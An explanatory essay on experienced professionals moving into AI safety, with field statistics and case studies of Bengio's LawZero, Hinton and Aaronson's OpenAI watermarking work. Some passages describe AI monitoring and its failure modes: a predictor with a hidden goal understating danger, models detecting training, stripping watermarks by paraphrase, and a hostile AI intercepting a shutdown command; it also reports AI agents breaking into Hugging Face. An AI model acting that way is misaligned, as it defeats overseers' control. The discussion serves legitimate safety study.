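# Moving into AI safety in mid-career from other professions

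## Who moves into AI safety in mid-career, and where they go

AI safety is research, policy and supporting work to reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. These harms include the use of AI to design biological weapons or attack computer networks, and a loss of human control over systems more capable than people. In 2017 only a few dozen people worked on these risks full time, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The field has since grown to at least a thousand people. New entrants now include experienced professionals (people with roughly five or more years of work in another field), among them software engineers, professors, lawyers, civil servants and managers.

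### The work and the employers

80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* lists career paths including technical research, governance and policy, fieldbuilding, security and hardware. Technical researchers work largely on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, and on ways for people to supervise such systems. The Korean daily Segye Ilbo described several job advertisements for this work in *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들* (2026). OpenAI wanted alignment researchers to design experiments on whether a model follows human intentions, and to develop methods for people to understand and oversee its decisions. Anthropic's sample project was to train a model to defeat safety techniques and then measure how well the existing defences hold up.

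AI governance is the part of the field concerned with laws, institutions, standards and company policy. Security specialists protect AI companies' models and networks from intruders. Fieldbuilders recruit and train people for all the other jobs by running courses, events and fellowships (fixed-length paid placements, usually lasting a few months, with training or mentoring). Some fieldbuilders also decide which projects receive grants. People who do the work any organisation needs, such as finance, recruitment, communications and management, are known in the field as "generalists". The term is a little misleading, since many of them are specialists in their own professions.

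AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ safety researchers, security engineers and policy staff, who work close to the newest models. Nonprofits include research groups such as Redwood Research, think tanks such as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and training organisations such as BlueDot Impact; most rely on grants. Universities employ professors and research staff, who often combine AI safety with other topics. Governments have set up their own institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, many of the people these institutes hired came from the nonprofit sector and had gained their experience in donor-funded fellowships or research programmes.

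### Four kinds of move

"Moving into AI safety" can mean at least four different things, and advice that suits one person may be useless to another.

The smallest change is to do much the same job for a new employer, as when a finance director, recruiter or head of operations leaves a company or public body for an AI safety organisation. These newcomers lack knowledge of the field's ideas, organisations, people and disputes. There is room for them, however. The fieldbuilding guide from 80,000 Hours describes a field with many early-career staff and few seasoned managers, where experienced people sometimes manage others out of necessity although it is not what they do best.

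Others apply the same expertise to a new problem. A liability lawyer studies who should pay when an AI system causes damage, and a former start-up investor assesses grant applications. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), is funding this kind of move among mathematicians. Its post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from the second half of 2026, reports an initial $10 million to help Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. 80,000 Hours advises that a cybersecurity expert or a grantmaker from a major foundation may be a strong candidate for a job at an AI safety funder without any formal background in AI safety, but will still have to learn the basics.

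Retraining means learning a new main skill. The standard case is the software engineer who becomes a machine-learning researcher, but technical people also retrain for policy work. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory of ways into the field, lists an intensive course in Washington for them. Most training places are for research. Two fieldbuilding organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that about 2,000 research fellows and only about 300 other fellows will go through programmes in 2026. Many of the research fellows are at the start of their careers, so the 2,000 is not a count of career-changers.

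Finally, a person can keep their old job and contribute through advice, contracts or part-time work. 80,000 Hours suggests that people who already have experience mentor or facilitate on a course, organise a talk or workshop, or join a project part-time. Grantmakers consult outside experts when a proposal goes beyond their knowledge, and at least one grantmaker at Coefficient Giving has headhunted board members for organisations he funds. A board member or occasional adviser may do useful work for years without changing career.

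The four kinds of move overlap. A security engineer who joins an AI company does a familiar job, but part of the threat may now be the model itself, so the move could count as a new employer or a new problem. People also combine moves. Someone might help run an evening course while employed elsewhere, take a fellowship the next year, and only then resign. The distinction is still useful because the moves carry different risks. Someone who retrains sets aside a skill that took years to acquire, while a part-time adviser can stop at any point, having lost only some evenings.

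### How many people there are

No one has a reliable headcount of the field, and estimates differ mainly because they cover different groups of people. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, February 2026) cites a 2025 count of 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI (risks of human extinction or an equally permanent disempowerment of humanity). Qureshi thought this was probably too low, because it covers only organisations that describe their work as AI safety, and put the real number at "a few thousand".

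The compiler reached the figure of 1,100 by listing about 120 organisations and making an intuitive guess at the full-time staff of each, based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. Roughly 600 people were in technical work and 500 in everything else. At the AI companies, the compiler counted only teams that work on safety full time. The total leaves out researchers who split their week between safety and ordinary model development, and professors who advise a think tank on the side. Of the four kinds of move, a count like this is therefore most likely to miss the one in which people keep their old job.

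Estimates of the field's size depend on which jobs count as AI safety. 80,000 Hours reports that more than 7,000 people have taken BlueDot Impact's courses since 2021, and that nearly 1,000 of them now hold full-time AI safety roles. The 2025 count put the whole field at 1,100 people, so BlueDot's former students would make up almost all of it, which is hard to believe. The field has grown since then, but the likelier explanation is that BlueDot's figure includes jobs in companies and governments that the 2025 count leaves out.

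An earlier estimate had the same difficulty. In *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*, which appeared on the forum LessWrong in January 2023, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people worked directly on the problem, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. It estimated that about 800 more worked in complementary roles, but called that number highly uncertain. The field had about 400 or 1,200 members depending on whether supporting staff were counted, and many experienced professionals end up in supporting work. The columnist Olson (2026) looked more narrowly at staffing in the AI companies in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, and suggested that everyone focused on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people.

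The field is small on any of these counts. Qureshi points out that the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees. The World Health Organization has more than 8,000. A few hundred experienced arrivals would barely enlarge the public health workforce, but they could change what the AI safety field can do, provided organisations found a use for them.

### How much money there is

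Funding is easier to measure, since most of it comes from one place. All donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017. According to 80,000 Hours, Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. 80,000 Hours' best guess is that all philanthropic funding of the field up to the middle of 2026 comes to under $5 billion. 80,000 Hours received the 2025 figure privately, and it was not public as of August 2026. The 80,000 Hours guide discloses that Coefficient is the organization's main funder and used to employ the guide's author.

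Coefficient Giving reports committing $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. The gap between $351 million and "over $400 million" may come from AI grants outside those three categories, such as policy work, though neither organisation explains it. The billion dollars for 2025 in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) is a separate figure that covers everything Coefficient supports.

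Some of the committed money will also be spread over several years. More than $70 million for Redwood Research is to last two years, and $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, is to last three, so the jobs this money pays for will open gradually. Even so, commitments have nearly tripled in a year, while the compiler of the 2025 headcount estimated that staff numbers were growing by 20 to 30 per cent a year. Coefficient Giving concludes that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Many applicants would disagree, since a single vacancy can draw hundreds of them.

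### Why more experienced people are arriving in 2026

The best-known statistic comes from LinkedIn, which announced at the beginning of October 2026 that AI safety vacancies had risen 91% in twelve months, while hiring in many other fields was subdued. However, the label covers a broad range of work. The Ukrainian site InternetUA, in *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), illustrated the news with jobs such as a child-safety policy strategist at Google and an Anthropic analyst who enforces safety rules, including those that protect children. These are serious jobs, but they are not what most people who worry about losing control of AI have in mind. Vacancies also measure employer demand, and nobody has published a comparable figure for the number of experienced people who moved into the field.

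The reasons people give for the influx rest on weaker evidence. The most visible reason is public alarm. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in an attack lasting several days. The blog Astral Codex Ten collected the reactions in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* and judged that even a well-known OpenAI researcher seemed spooked. In September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that neither company was acting responsibly. His warning drew more than 170 million views, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*, and was followed by interviews on national television. Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, also credits the resignation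 with bringing public attention to AI safety. These events are good evidence of attention, but it is unknown how many viewers went on to change jobs, and anyone who began a move in September would probably not have a new post by October.

Public appeals for talent have grown blunter over the same period. Rodriguez opens *It's still up to us in 2027*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, with "We need you — yes, you — to pivot to work on AI safety". She says she used to answer "maybe" when people in other worthwhile jobs asked whether they should switch, but will no longer hedge. Coefficient Giving tells readers outside its circle that the field needs "many more" ambitious people. These invitations are genuine, but both come from organisations that work to grow the field, and the funding ties between those organisations mean the two appeals are not independent.

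The evidence that job losses in government and technology lead people to AI safety is testimony from a set of 25 interviews. Eighteen were with experienced professionals trying to enter the field, and seven were with leaders of organisations and recruitment specialists. The professionals had 15 years of experience on average, and some had more than 30, in areas including law, healthcare, operations and education. Five interviewees said that public discussion of AI risk was reaching people outside the existing community just as upheaval in government, nonprofits and large technology companies was putting experienced staff on the job market. Two people, each with more than 25 years in government or international policy, knew of groups of colleagues who were considering the move. They may well be right, but they were describing other people's plans, and nobody has matched layoffs to later jobs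 in AI safety.

The interviews suggest that the influx has more than one cause. One senior professional's hiring process lasted eight months, so it must have begun before the July attack. Interviewees also gave personal motives, including parenthood and a wish to use their long institutional experience on a problem that mattered to them.

### What the evidence cannot show

No register of these moves exists. The headcounts do not record what people did before, and LinkedIn's figure covers vacancies. Nobody can therefore say what share of the experienced people who try to enter AI safety succeed, how long they stay, or which of the four kinds of move is most common.

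First-person accounts fill part of the gap, but people who succeed write them more often. A lawyer who applied for a year and then went back to practice has little reason to publish the story, and some reason to keep quiet in a small field where an interviewer may later be a referee. An account of a successful move can show that a route exists and what it was like to take it, but not how likely it is to work or which of the writer's choices mattered. Even if everyone who got in had built a side project and gone to conferences, most of those who didn't get in might have done the same.

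Interview studies can have the opposite bias. Most of the 18 professionals came forward after the interviewers published an earlier article about problems in the field's hiring, and people with a grievance had more reason to respond. The interviewers also did not separate people who had found a position in the field from those still trying.

Figures from training programmes also include some people who would have entered the field anyway. To account for this, 80,000 Hours supposes that BlueDot's courses made each of its nearly 1,000 placed participants about 10% more likely to join, which would equal nearly 100 careers. The 10% is illustrative, and nobody has measured the true figure.

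## Two eminent scientists who changed direction: Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are probably the most famous people to have turned to AI safety late in a career. With Yann LeCun they won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for helping to develop deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, in which large neural networks are trained on data. In the spring of 2023 both began to warn that the technology might lead to catastrophe. Bengio then started a new research programme and an organisation to pursue it, while Hinton left his employer and focused on warning the public. Their fame makes their experience a poor guide to anyone else's chances, but Bengio has written about his reasons in unusual detail.

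### What changed Bengio's mind

In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio describes most of the career he began in 1986 as pure science. He wanted to know whether a few simple principles could explain intelligence, and he rarely thought about misuse because his systems were so far from human ability. As industry took up deep learning, he became more interested in its social effects. He contributed to the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI in 2017 and 2018 and later led a working group of the Global Partnership on AI. He was mostly concerned about discrimination and autonomous weapons.

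Bengio already knew the argument that people might lose control of AI. In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book on the subject, and understood the reasoning but did not change what he worked on. He expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries. He was trying to give neural networks "system 2" abilities, meaning slow, deliberate reasoning as opposed to quick intuition.

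When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by its abilities than reassured by its flaws. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, even though he suspected its makers had changed little except the amount of computing power and data. He had also spent more than two years on a training method that might close the remaining gap. He shortened his estimate of the time to human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

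Hinton argued that computers can exchange what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster than people, who convey about 39 bits per second in speech, so a machine built on the principles of human intelligence would soon surpass human intelligence. Bengio signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, read more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. The case for concern was much the same as in 2019, but he now thought the danger might arrive within his lifetime, and his own research gave him reason to think so.

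### Doubting a life's work

The BBC reported in a May 2023 headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, and *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks*, a newsletter item from the same year, repeated the word. Bengio denies ever saying it. He had told the BBC that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their identity around doing something useful for humanity. In his essay, he adds that accepting the argument requires researchers to question the value of their own work, and that most people would rather find a reassuring reason not to. He mentions his 20-month-old grandchild and admits that on some days he wished he could brush the thoughts away. Later that year, he told TIME that the experience was like being told, after a life of apparently good conduct, that you had been building a bomb.

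Bengio wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he would really like to be convinced there was no need to worry. In January 2026, he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because his latest research pointed to a technical solution. He may be right about the research, but his own remarks about comforting arguments apply here too, since a scientist who has suffered over a problem has reason to want his solution to work.

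### The posts he left and the posts he took

Bengio gave up little in formal terms. When he launched his nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025, he planned to step down as scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute he had founded, according to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*. His website now lists him as Mila's scientific adviser. He remains a full professor at the Université de Montréal and holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, so he would still have a job if LawZero closed.

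Since late 2023, Bengio has also led the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of AI's capabilities and risks to which over 100 experts contribute, with nominations from more than 30 countries and international organisations. He sits on a United Nations scientific advisory board and has addressed the Security Council. He is also co-president and scientific director of LawZero. He began planning it in the spring of 2024, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). Of the four kinds of move, his is closest to applying existing expertise to a new problem.

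### How Scientist AI would work

Companies train current models to be assistants, which are meant to please their users. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that this leads to flattery and to goals that the developers never intended. Bengio's alternative is a system that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. In *Introducing LawZero*, he compares it to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without behaving like one.

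*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of Scientist AI's design. A language model normally learns to continue whatever people have written, including their lies and expressions of ambition. Scientist AI would instead learn from records of who made which claim, and when. If a company writes that its product is safe, the dataset records only that the company made the claim. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs are entered as facts.

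The system then has to explain these records. For every claim, one of the possible explanations must be that the claim is true. Others might be that the author was mistaken or had something to sell. The part of the system that weighs them, the Predictor, estimates a Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of a statement once all the evidence has been taken into account. In symbols, the Predictor Q should satisfy

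Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D),

where y is the statement in question, x is what the user asks the system to assume, and D is the dataset. The probabilities P start from a broad prior that favours simple explanations. Even with a perfect Predictor the answer could be wrong, because the data might be misleading. Honesty here means only that nothing except the evidence and the prior influences the answer.

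A second component, called the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements for hard questions. If the question is whether a mathematical conjecture is true, these might be the steps of a proof. The Predictor assigns a probability to each step, and the system averages over several such explanations. Users can read the steps instead of seeing only a number.

Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that the developers fix the dataset in advance and never reward or select a version of the Predictor because of what happens after people act on its answers. The Predictor can still forecast those effects, just as a weather forecaster can predict that a storm warning will empty the beaches without being paid according to how many people stay at home.

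To check an AI agent, ordinary code would send the Predictor each action the agent proposes, and the Predictor would estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the action. If the action raises that probability by more than a set threshold, the code blocks it. People choose the harm and the threshold, and can inspect the code. Bengio told the Guardian that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. This is demanding because LawZero would have to keep up with the largest companies or persuade one of them to train the system.

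Much of this design continues Bengio's earlier work. The newer parts are the treatment of claims as evidence about the people who make them and the ban on training for consequences. The pairing of a quick Predictor with a deliberate Explainer is recognisably his system 2 project. The Explainer draws on amortised inference, in which a neural network learns to propose likely explanations directly because searching through all of them would take too long. Bengio had worked on this with generative flow networks, which learn to sample many good candidates in proportion to their quality instead of settling on the best one. In 2022 he and colleagues used them to sample possible causal structures behind a set of data, and in a 2024 paper they applied the same idea to chains of reasoning in language models. This continuity left him less exposed than many career-changers to the pivot penalty, the measured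 fall in the impact of researchers' work as they move away from their earlier subjects.

### The main objection

Critics of such schemes doubt that a very capable predictor would remain without goals. Training might produce an internal process that pursues its own aim and answers accurately most of the time, but understates the danger of the actions it favours. This could happen without anyone intending it, because developers do not choose the internal workings of a neural network.

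Bengio and colleagues reply that training without rewards for consequences gives the system no reason to acquire such a goal, and that one is very unlikely to arise by accident. To cause a serious catastrophe, a Predictor would have to make many mistakes that all pointed the same way. They prove that

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

They define R by sorting randomly initialised Predictors into groups whose members have about the same training error. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. They illustrate R with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose serious harm required the guardrail to misjudge 100 exchanges with each of 100 users, and one Predictor in 100 made any given mistake. If the mistakes were independent, the share of Predictors making all 10,000 mistakes would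 be 10 to the power of minus 20,000.

A hidden goal, however, would make the mistakes depend on one another. Bengio and colleagues do not assume independence in the theorem, but the argument then depends on C and R being small, and they acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice. Tests could find enough dangerous Predictors to refute a claim that R is small, but could not prove the claim. A critic who expects training to create hidden goals will expect C to be large, so the theorem makes the disagreement more precise but does not resolve it.

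A related difficulty is that a system's answers may not reflect everything it represents internally. Requiring explanations in ordinary language should help, since an auditor can check them for signs of scheming, but Bengio and colleagues concede that this check could miss knowledge the system never puts into words. Their argument also does not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that others might build on top of the Predictor.

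### LawZero in late 2026

LawZero opened with $30 million from donors including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and one of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisations, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts the figure at $40 million, which is probably the same sum in Canadian dollars. Later backers include the Gates Foundation. On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany for researchers, computing infrastructure and an office in Berlin. The final amount may be smaller than C$300 million, but BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* left out the "up to".

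LawZero had roughly 40 staff in July 2026, and its executive director, Sam Ramadori, thought it could reach 100 within a year. In June, LawZero (2026) reported a research team of more than 25 and a target of about 70 by the end of the year. It was looking for machine-learning scientists, developers, evaluation experts and "even Mathematicians", so Bengio's change of direction may also create jobs for less famous people making the same move.

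The results so far are mainly theoretical. Bengio and colleagues specify what converting raw text into attributed claims must achieve, but do not supply a finished method. In late November, LawZero's *Research* page listed one experimental study, a non-technical overview and a long position paper. In the study, the experimenters disturbed the internal activity of language models while the models processed a particular sentence, then asked them which sentence had been affected. The models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances resembles a common training technique, so a model might be able to detect when it is in training. The study does not test whether Scientist AI would work. Patriquin found that LawZero's managers were still undecided about the eventual product, and that their immediate aim was a guardrail for other companies' models.

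### Hinton's different course

Hinton left Google in May 2023, after about ten years there. He explained on Twitter that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, and added that the company had acted very responsibly. His age was also a factor. He was 75, and told MIT Technology Review that he was getting too old for technical work that required him to remember many details. Bengio, who is 16 years younger, could expect to spend years on a new line of research.

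Since then, Hinton has contributed by speaking publicly, signing statements and lobbying. He and Bengio were the lead signatories of the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as the podcast Obsolete recounts. In August 2024 they joined Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig in writing to California's legislative leaders and governor to support SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. In October 2024 Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics, which gave his warnings more publicity.

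A retired scientist can start warning the public at once, without staff or a laboratory. The effect of such warnings is harder to trace than that of a research programme, although Hinton's did influence Bengio.

### Peers who think they are mistaken

LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, told the BBC in June 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". He thinks the idea that an intelligent machine would want to dominate people is a projection of human nature, and he expects engineers to make AI safe by gradual improvement, as they did with jet engines. That month, he and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in Toronto. Mitchell doubts that a machine clever enough to overpower humanity would fail to understand what people meant by their instructions. She also worries that talk of extinction distracts from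 harms that AI already causes.

Bengio once believed several of the sceptics' arguments, including that human-level AI was too distant to prepare for. That argument has become much less convincing since 2023 because AI systems have improved so quickly. LeCun's point about motives does not depend on when human-level AI arrives, and Bengio partly shares it, since Scientist AI makes sense only if great intelligence can exist without a wish to control anything. They disagree about whether companies will get such a machine by ordinary engineering or need to change how they train it.

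### What eminence made possible

An unknown professor with the same theory would have had great difficulty raising $30 million before showing that it worked. The government commitment could reach somewhat over US$200 million, more than Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024. Bengio's reputation was not the only attraction, since Canada and Germany also want AI industries of their own, but it surely helped that Canada's AI minister had appeared at public events with him. LawZero's board, announced in January (LawZero, 2026), includes the historian Yuval Noah Harari and a former justice of California's Supreme Court, and a former prime minister of Sweden joined its advisory council.

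Fame has been less useful for changing what companies do. Bengio was the lead signatory of the pause letter, but the companies carried on training. His later op-ed, "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies", addresses their employees directly. This is contentious advice for an experienced engineer choosing between a safety job at such a company and one outside it. Bengio heads an organisation that is hiring, and the advice is easier to follow for someone who, like him, has a professorship to fall back on.

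## A professor on leave: Scott Aaronson at OpenAI

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, tried working on AI safety without giving up his job. He had spent about twenty years studying what quantum computers can and cannot do. In June 2022, aged 41, he took a year's leave to work for OpenAI. He stayed for two years, then went back to Texas, where he now runs a research group on alignment. Like Bengio, he was already eminent, so he got better terms than most professors could expect, but his reputation was in another subject. He has blogged about the move from the start, including his doubts.

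### Recruited through a blog

Aaronson had known the case for worrying about AI since the mid-2000s but had kept his distance from it. Even if a superintelligent machine might one day kill everyone, he could not see what anyone should do about it now. He thought a science needed either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory to show researchers when they had gone wrong, and alignment had neither. GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2 changed his mind because researchers could test ideas on them. In his slides *Reform AI Alignment* (Aaronson, 2023), he advised researchers to "start where you can make progress", whatever the worry.

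Readers of Scott Aaronson's blog had asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. He replied that, more than money, he needed a technical question, even a small one, that someone could answer and on which he had an unusual angle. Jan Leike of OpenAI saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious. After long conversations with Leike and others, Aaronson decided that he was, as he recounts in *OpenAI!*, the post announcing his leave. Some critics said he had waited until the subject was respectable. He admitted this, though he thought he had principled reasons for waiting.

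OpenAI wanted Aaronson's knowledge of computational complexity, the study of how much computing different problems require. One famous result concerns interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier checks the claims of a much more powerful and untrustworthy prover by asking it a series of questions. Leike's team hoped that people might check a superhuman AI in a similar way. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, also argued that "we tried it and it worked" was not good enough for safety, so it mattered what researchers could prove. But these theorems apply only to precise mathematical statements, and nobody knows how to write "this AI will be nice" as one. Aaronson later suggested that working out how to do so might be 90% of the problem.

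Aaronson did not have to retrain. When a commenter called AI a young person's game, he answered that he would be doing complexity theory, as he always had, in a new domain. Paul Christiano, his former student at MIT, had left quantum computing for AI safety years earlier and had already brought ideas from complexity theory into the field.

### How the watermark works

Aaronson's best-known project at OpenAI was a way to mark text so that the company could later prove its model had written it. He intended it to help counter plagiarism, mass propaganda and impersonation.

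A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and ordinary software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson left the model alone and changed only the random choice. In place of dice he used a pseudorandom function, a calculation whose results look random to anyone who lacks a secret key. Aaronson, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, explained the idea to students in November 2022. The function takes a short run of tokens, including the candidate for the next place, and gives each candidate i a number r_i between 0 and 1. If the model's probability for that candidate is p_i, the system picks the token with the largest value of

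r_i^(1/p_i).

Suppose the text so far is "I would like a cup of", and the model gives "coffee" a probability of 0.75 and "tea" 0.25. The exponents are 4/3 for coffee and 4 for tea. If the key produces 0.5 for coffee and 0.9 for tea, coffee scores about 0.40 and tea about 0.66, so the system writes "tea". If the key had produced 0.7 for tea, tea would have scored 0.24 and the system would have written "coffee".

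Over many different contexts, coffee must still win three times in four, or the watermark would change how the model writes. Coffee wins whenever r_tea^4 is smaller than r_coffee^(4/3), which is the same as saying that r_tea is smaller than r_coffee^(1/3). Since r_tea is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of this for a given r_coffee is simply r_coffee^(1/3). Averaging over all the values r_coffee can take gives

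∫₀¹ r^(1/3) dr = 3/4,

which is the probability the model assigned. The same holds for any number of tokens. A reader without the key cannot tell the difference, and the quality of the text does not suffer.

Someone with the key can recompute the number attached to each token. In human text these numbers average 0.5, because the writer chose the words without reference to the key. In watermarked text the average is higher, because a high number makes a token more likely to be chosen. In the example, coffee's number averages 0.57 when coffee is chosen and tea's averages 0.80 when tea is chosen, which makes 0.63 overall. One word isn't enough to identify a watermark, but over 300 such choices the average for human text would rarely stray more than about 0.03 from 0.5, so 0.63 would be unmistakable. Aaronson's detector adds up a function of the numbers instead of taking a plain average, but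 it works on the same principle.

Real text gives a weaker signal than this example, since many words are nearly forced by the ones before them. A list of the first hundred prime numbers cannot carry a watermark at all, because the model has no choice about what comes next. A prototype by the OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner needed a few hundred tokens to give a reasonable signal. The watermark remains detectable if someone inserts a few words or reorders some sentences, because most of the short runs of tokens stay intact. Paraphrasing the text with another AI removes it, as does asking for the essay in French and then putting it through Google Translate.

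The watermark is a good example of transferred expertise. Pseudorandom functions come from cryptography, a field close to Aaronson's own, and because his method does not use the internal workings of the neural network, he could prove how much text a detector would need. His other main proposal borrowed more from cryptography and has fared less well. He suggested hiding a secret shutdown command in a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that even the model could not find it. He has since pointed out that a command nobody can detect may still be removable. A hostile AI could wrap itself in code that intercepts the command, or train a successor that lacks it.

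### Why OpenAI did not use it

In May 2024, Aaronson wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that he still hoped to spend his last months at the company "shepherding watermarking toward deployment". OpenAI never deployed his method. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk he wrote up in December 2025, Aaronson said one reason was that customers might hate the idea and leave for a competitor. He had earlier given another reason in an Axios interview, *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025). If OpenAI offered the public a detector, attackers could use it too, presumably to keep editing a text until it passed.

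The first problem is commercial and has little to do with the quality of the research. If only one company watermarks its output, it takes all the commercial risk, and cheats can move to a rival's model. Aaronson was a temporary contractor without equity and had no say over the product. Other experienced newcomers to a large company can expect the same limit on what a good technical result can achieve.

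Google DeepMind has since deployed something Aaronson calls extremely similar, part of a system named SynthID, in its Gemini models. People have to apply to use the detector, and Aaronson complains that Google grants access too sparingly, so it is of limited use to the many colleagues who have begged him for a way to catch cheating students.

Some alignment researchers have told Aaronson that they care more about stopping a superintelligence from wiping out humanity than about term papers. He replies that watermarking raises the general question of whether anyone can mark an AI so that its outputs are always recognisable. This is a fair defence of the question but a weaker one of the existing method, since an AI that wanted to hide its work could paraphrase it.

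### Back in Texas

By January 2024 Aaronson's planned year of leave had become "a couple of years", he told The Texas Orator (2024). Leike resigned from OpenAI a few months later, half a year after the company's boardroom dispute. Sutskever also left after the dispute, and OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team the two men had led. Aaronson had lost his two bosses and his team, but his leave was due to end that summer anyway and he had a professorship to return to. He wrote that avoiding AI safety for 15 years now seemed a huge mistake, and that he would turn at least some of his academic work towards it.

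Coefficient Giving recommended a grant of $1,650,000 over three years to the university for Aaronson's research, according to the foundation Good Ventures. When he announced the grant in 2025, in *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, he already had two doctoral students and several undergraduates working on alignment problems. He wanted the group to be a "consulting shop" to which anyone in alignment could bring a theoretical question.

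One such question came from Christiano. It concerns a neural network that takes 2n bits as input and outputs n numbers. If the weights are random, each output is about as likely to be negative as positive, so any one input has roughly a 1 in 2^n chance of making all n outputs negative. There are 2^(2n) possible inputs, so this should happen for about 2^n of them. A network in which it never happens would be extremely unlikely unless some structure in the weights prevented it. Christiano conjectures that such a network always has a short, checkable proof that distinguishes it from a random one with high confidence. If he is right, researchers have more reason to hope that they can explain what a network does by studying its weights. Aaronson is sceptical and suspects that the reason it never happens may often be inscrutable.

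He and John Dunbar, an undergraduate, have not settled the conjecture, but they worked out which networks it makes sense for. With some activation functions (the rule that turns each artificial neuron's input into its output), a random network gives nearly the same answer to every input, so the conjecture doesn't make sense for it. For networks exponentially wider than they are deep, they proved that the answers to different inputs quickly become uncorrelated if and only if the activation function averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, doesn't meet this condition, but subtracting the right constant from its output fixes that.

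Aaronson is modest about his first few years of this work, saying he has no systematic answer to what theorists can do for alignment, only "a collection of vignettes". In *Archive for December, 2025*, Aaronson (2025) also admits that he doesn't know how to make advanced AI go well, and that he has basically followed a path of least resistance in his career. He may be undervaluing the watermark, which shaped an active area of research. But the hope that first attracted OpenAI, of using interactive proofs to make a superhuman AI tell the truth, has not been realized.

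His expertise may also be getting less scarce. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reported with evident unease that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released proofs of Valiant's conjecture on 23 November 2026. The conjecture had been a central problem in his field since the late 1970s. If AI systems can prove theorems of that kind, a complexity theorist's most useful contribution to safety may be to turn vague worries into precise conjectures. Aaronson had remarked in 2024 that requests to formalise something were very common, while well-posed conjectures were much rarer.

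### Leave, resignation and a redirected group

Aaronson gave up little permanently by taking leave. He kept his tenure, worked mostly from Texas and reserved 30% of his time for his quantum centre, students and postdocs. He hesitated most over having to tell students who had been counting on his quantum course that he would not teach it that year. He also signed a nondisclosure agreement and could not talk about the newest systems, although OpenAI was happy for him to discuss safety.

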